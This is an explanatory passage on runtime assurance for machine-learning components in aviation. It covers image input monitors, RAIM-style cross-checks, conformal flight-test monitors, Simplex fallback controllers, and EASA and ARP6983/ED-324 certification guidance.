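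The study tested deliberately simple monitors on one small detector and counted each image separately. A real system could compare a whole sequence of images, which might catch more errors and dismiss brief false alarms. But the study concluded that the monitors currently reject too many good answers for use in safety-critical systems. The problem would probably be worse with a better detector, because it would make fewer errors and a smaller share of the rejections would be justified.

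### Checking the answer against other evidence

An input monitor can detect an unusual image, but a cross-check tests the system's answer. If the camera system puts the aircraft 300 feet above the runway and a radio altimeter reads 450 feet, at least one is wrong. The comparison does not show which, as with the two angle-of-attack vanes on the 737 MAX, but the disagreement is enough to stop the aircraft from relying on either without a further check.

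*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a method from satellite navigation. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether their signals are consistent with a single position. A vision system can run a similar test on several points on the runway. Its model marks the points in the image and estimates how uncertain each mark is. The system then finds the aircraft position that best fits the marks and calculates the remaining mismatch.

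In its simplest form, the test adds up the squared mismatches, after dividing each one by its expected size:

T = Σ(rᵢ / σᵢ)²

Here rᵢ is the distance between a mark and where it should be, and σᵢ is the model's estimate of that mark's uncertainty. If the estimates are right, T follows a known statistical distribution, so an engineer can choose a threshold that gives, say, one false alarm in 1,000 images.

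On ordinary images, the results closely matched that distribution. The researchers also created faulty cases by moving some of the marked points 184 metres from their true locations, and the test separated these from the ordinary cases. This shows that the method can work, but success on artificial errors of one size is little evidence of how often the method would catch the model's natural mistakes.

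The test can also miss an error in which the model marks a parallel runway instead of the correct one, because all the points can still fit together perfectly, keeping T small. Comparing the result with satellite navigation would catch that error. The test is only partly independent of the model it monitors because it uses the model's own uncertainty estimates. If the model overestimates its uncertainty in unfamiliar conditions, T could be too small.

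*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that lets a test pilot choose the highest acceptable rate of missed failures. The monitor uses recent measurements to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second later, and warns the pilot if the prediction is close enough to states from recorded failures. It sets the threshold by ranking the prediction against those failures, so that it should miss no more than the chosen share of similar ones.

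The monitor was fitted ten times, each time with 50 unsafe trajectories, and tested on 500. The measured miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. With only 50 examples, the ranking cannot guarantee a miss rate much below one in 50. To meet a stricter limit, the monitor would have to warn all the time. The guarantee also depends on future failures resembling the recorded ones, and it does not limit false alarms.

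A quarter of a second is also too short for a person to react. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students with a perfect alarm took about 0.4 seconds just to press a key, so a pilot would still be reacting when the failure came. Predicting further ahead would give the pilot more time but would usually be less accurate.

### Handing control to a simpler system

A computer can act on a warning that leaves a pilot too little time to respond. In runtime assurance, the computer takes control away from the component that may be failing. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha.

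The learned controller runs the system in normal conditions because it performs better. Engineers have verified that a second, simpler controller can keep the system safe if it takes over within a known range of conditions. A monitor tracks how close the system is to the edge of that range, and a switch hands control to the simpler controller before the system crosses it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes this arrangement as pairing an unverified controller with a verifiable backup.

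With runtime assurance, engineers don't have to prove that the learned controller is safe on every possible input. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for this reason, as a complement to testing and verification before deployment. But engineers still have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, and show that control passes to the backup early enough.

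Suppose a learned controller is steering a drone towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and the backup can slow it by 4 metres per second every second. With half a second needed to detect the danger and switch, the drone needs this much room:

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 60 metres

If the engineers can prove a braking rate of only 2 metres per second squared, the switch has to happen 110 metres from the wall. The drone may be able to stop in 60 metres, so many of the earlier interventions will be unnecessary. These result from incomplete proof, so better verification would reduce their number without any change to the learned controller.

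Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. A "region of attraction" is the set of conditions from which the backup can bring the system back under control. Their method calculates this region during operation to suit the current conditions and can choose among several backups, which leaves the learned controller more freedom. They tested it on a robot following a path, first in two kinds of simulation and then on real hardware. The system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and it protected a controller that had learned by copying examples. A ground robot can usually stop, though, which makes a safe fallback much easier to find than in an aircraft.

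The arrangement also fails if the monitor receives wrong information. If the learned controller and the monitor both get the aircraft's position from the same camera model, one position error can cause the controller to steer wrongly and prevent the monitor from detecting the problem. This is another common-cause failure, and extra copies of the model may not prevent it because, as *Synergistic Simplex* notes, learned components can share design faults.

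Some tasks have no simple backup. A conventional program can hold an aircraft level, but Dario and colleagues point out that vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks, the type of model they tested. If a landing system's camera seems unreliable, the aircraft could climb away and try again, which does not require finding the runway. But an aircraft that did this whenever any of the three monitors rejected an image would hardly ever land, since together they rejected 41% of the ordinary images. It would need to wait for several rejections in a row before climbing away, and it would lose height while waiting for each extra image.

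A false handover can also be dangerous, like a false stick push near the ground. The pilot needs to know that a handover has happened and which controller is flying. Otherwise, a handover that protects the aircraft from one failure may leave the pilot confused when the next one occurs.

### What aviation guidance and standards require

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has published the most detailed guidance on these questions, but much of it is not yet binding. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them. EASA wrote that the paper was not "definitive or detailed guidance", though the agency could use its contents when assessing individual projects.

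Under Issue 02, an applicant should design the system to indicate how confident it is in its output. The system should also monitor whether the range and distribution of its inputs stay within the specified operating conditions, whether its outputs stay within performance limits, and whether its confidence stays high enough. Engineers should record the results of this monitoring. If the system fails, it should diagnose the fault and alert the user with a light or sound.

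EASA's objectives cover both natural cues and added monitors. Requiring a confidence score does not guarantee a good warning, because the score may be poorly calibrated. Checking inputs is a stronger safeguard, but the runway experiment shows that a simple check can miss many errors. The objectives set no general limit on misses or false alarms, so the applicant and the regulator must agree on what is acceptable for each use.

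Issue 02 also tells applicants to decide whether the remaining risk calls for a further layer of protection. EASA's example, which is close to the Simplex approach, is a monitor on the output that can shut down the AI function and return to a traditional backup. The protection has to be independent of the learned component only if the applicant finds this necessary in the safety assessment. Independence seems necessary for any function whose failure could kill people.

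In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta (2025) describe supervision of the operating conditions as mandatory under certification guidance. This fairly describes what a designer should prepare for, though EASA presents its objectives as an early indication of future requirements.

EASA has since moved towards formal rules, publishing a proposal (NPA 2025-07) on 10 November 2025 for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA describes it as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and intends it to support later use across aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

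In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and more advanced automation that may operate without a person present (EASA, 2026). When nobody is there to notice a natural cue, such a system will depend entirely on its monitors and backups.

For a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA listed questions that regulators could ask applicants. They include how the operator will detect falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after the system enters service. EASA also said that model updates could cause problems. An applicant who plans to detect a fall in accuracy from a few daily checks should have to show how long detection would take.

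The main industry standard for developing and certifying aircraft equipment that uses machine learning has taken longer than planned. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards organisations, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write the standard, which is called both ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and slides from SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. *GURU*, from November 2026, still describes the standard as in development.

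The companion documents may take longer. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists target dates of December 2026 for the documents on human factors and information security, and June 2027 for supporting information and an analysis of reinforcement learning. A manufacturer designing a monitor now must therefore work from drafts and agree the details with its regulator.

ASTM International's F3269, an industry standard for runtime assurance, describes how to bound the behaviour of a complex aircraft function with a monitor and a backup. The standard is binding only if a regulator adopts it.

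EASA also limits how much can depend on a learned component. Development levels for aviation equipment run from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no effect on safety. In Issue 02, EASA said it would initially accept only applications whose AI components contained nothing at level A or B. It plans to revisit this limit as it gains experience with the technology.
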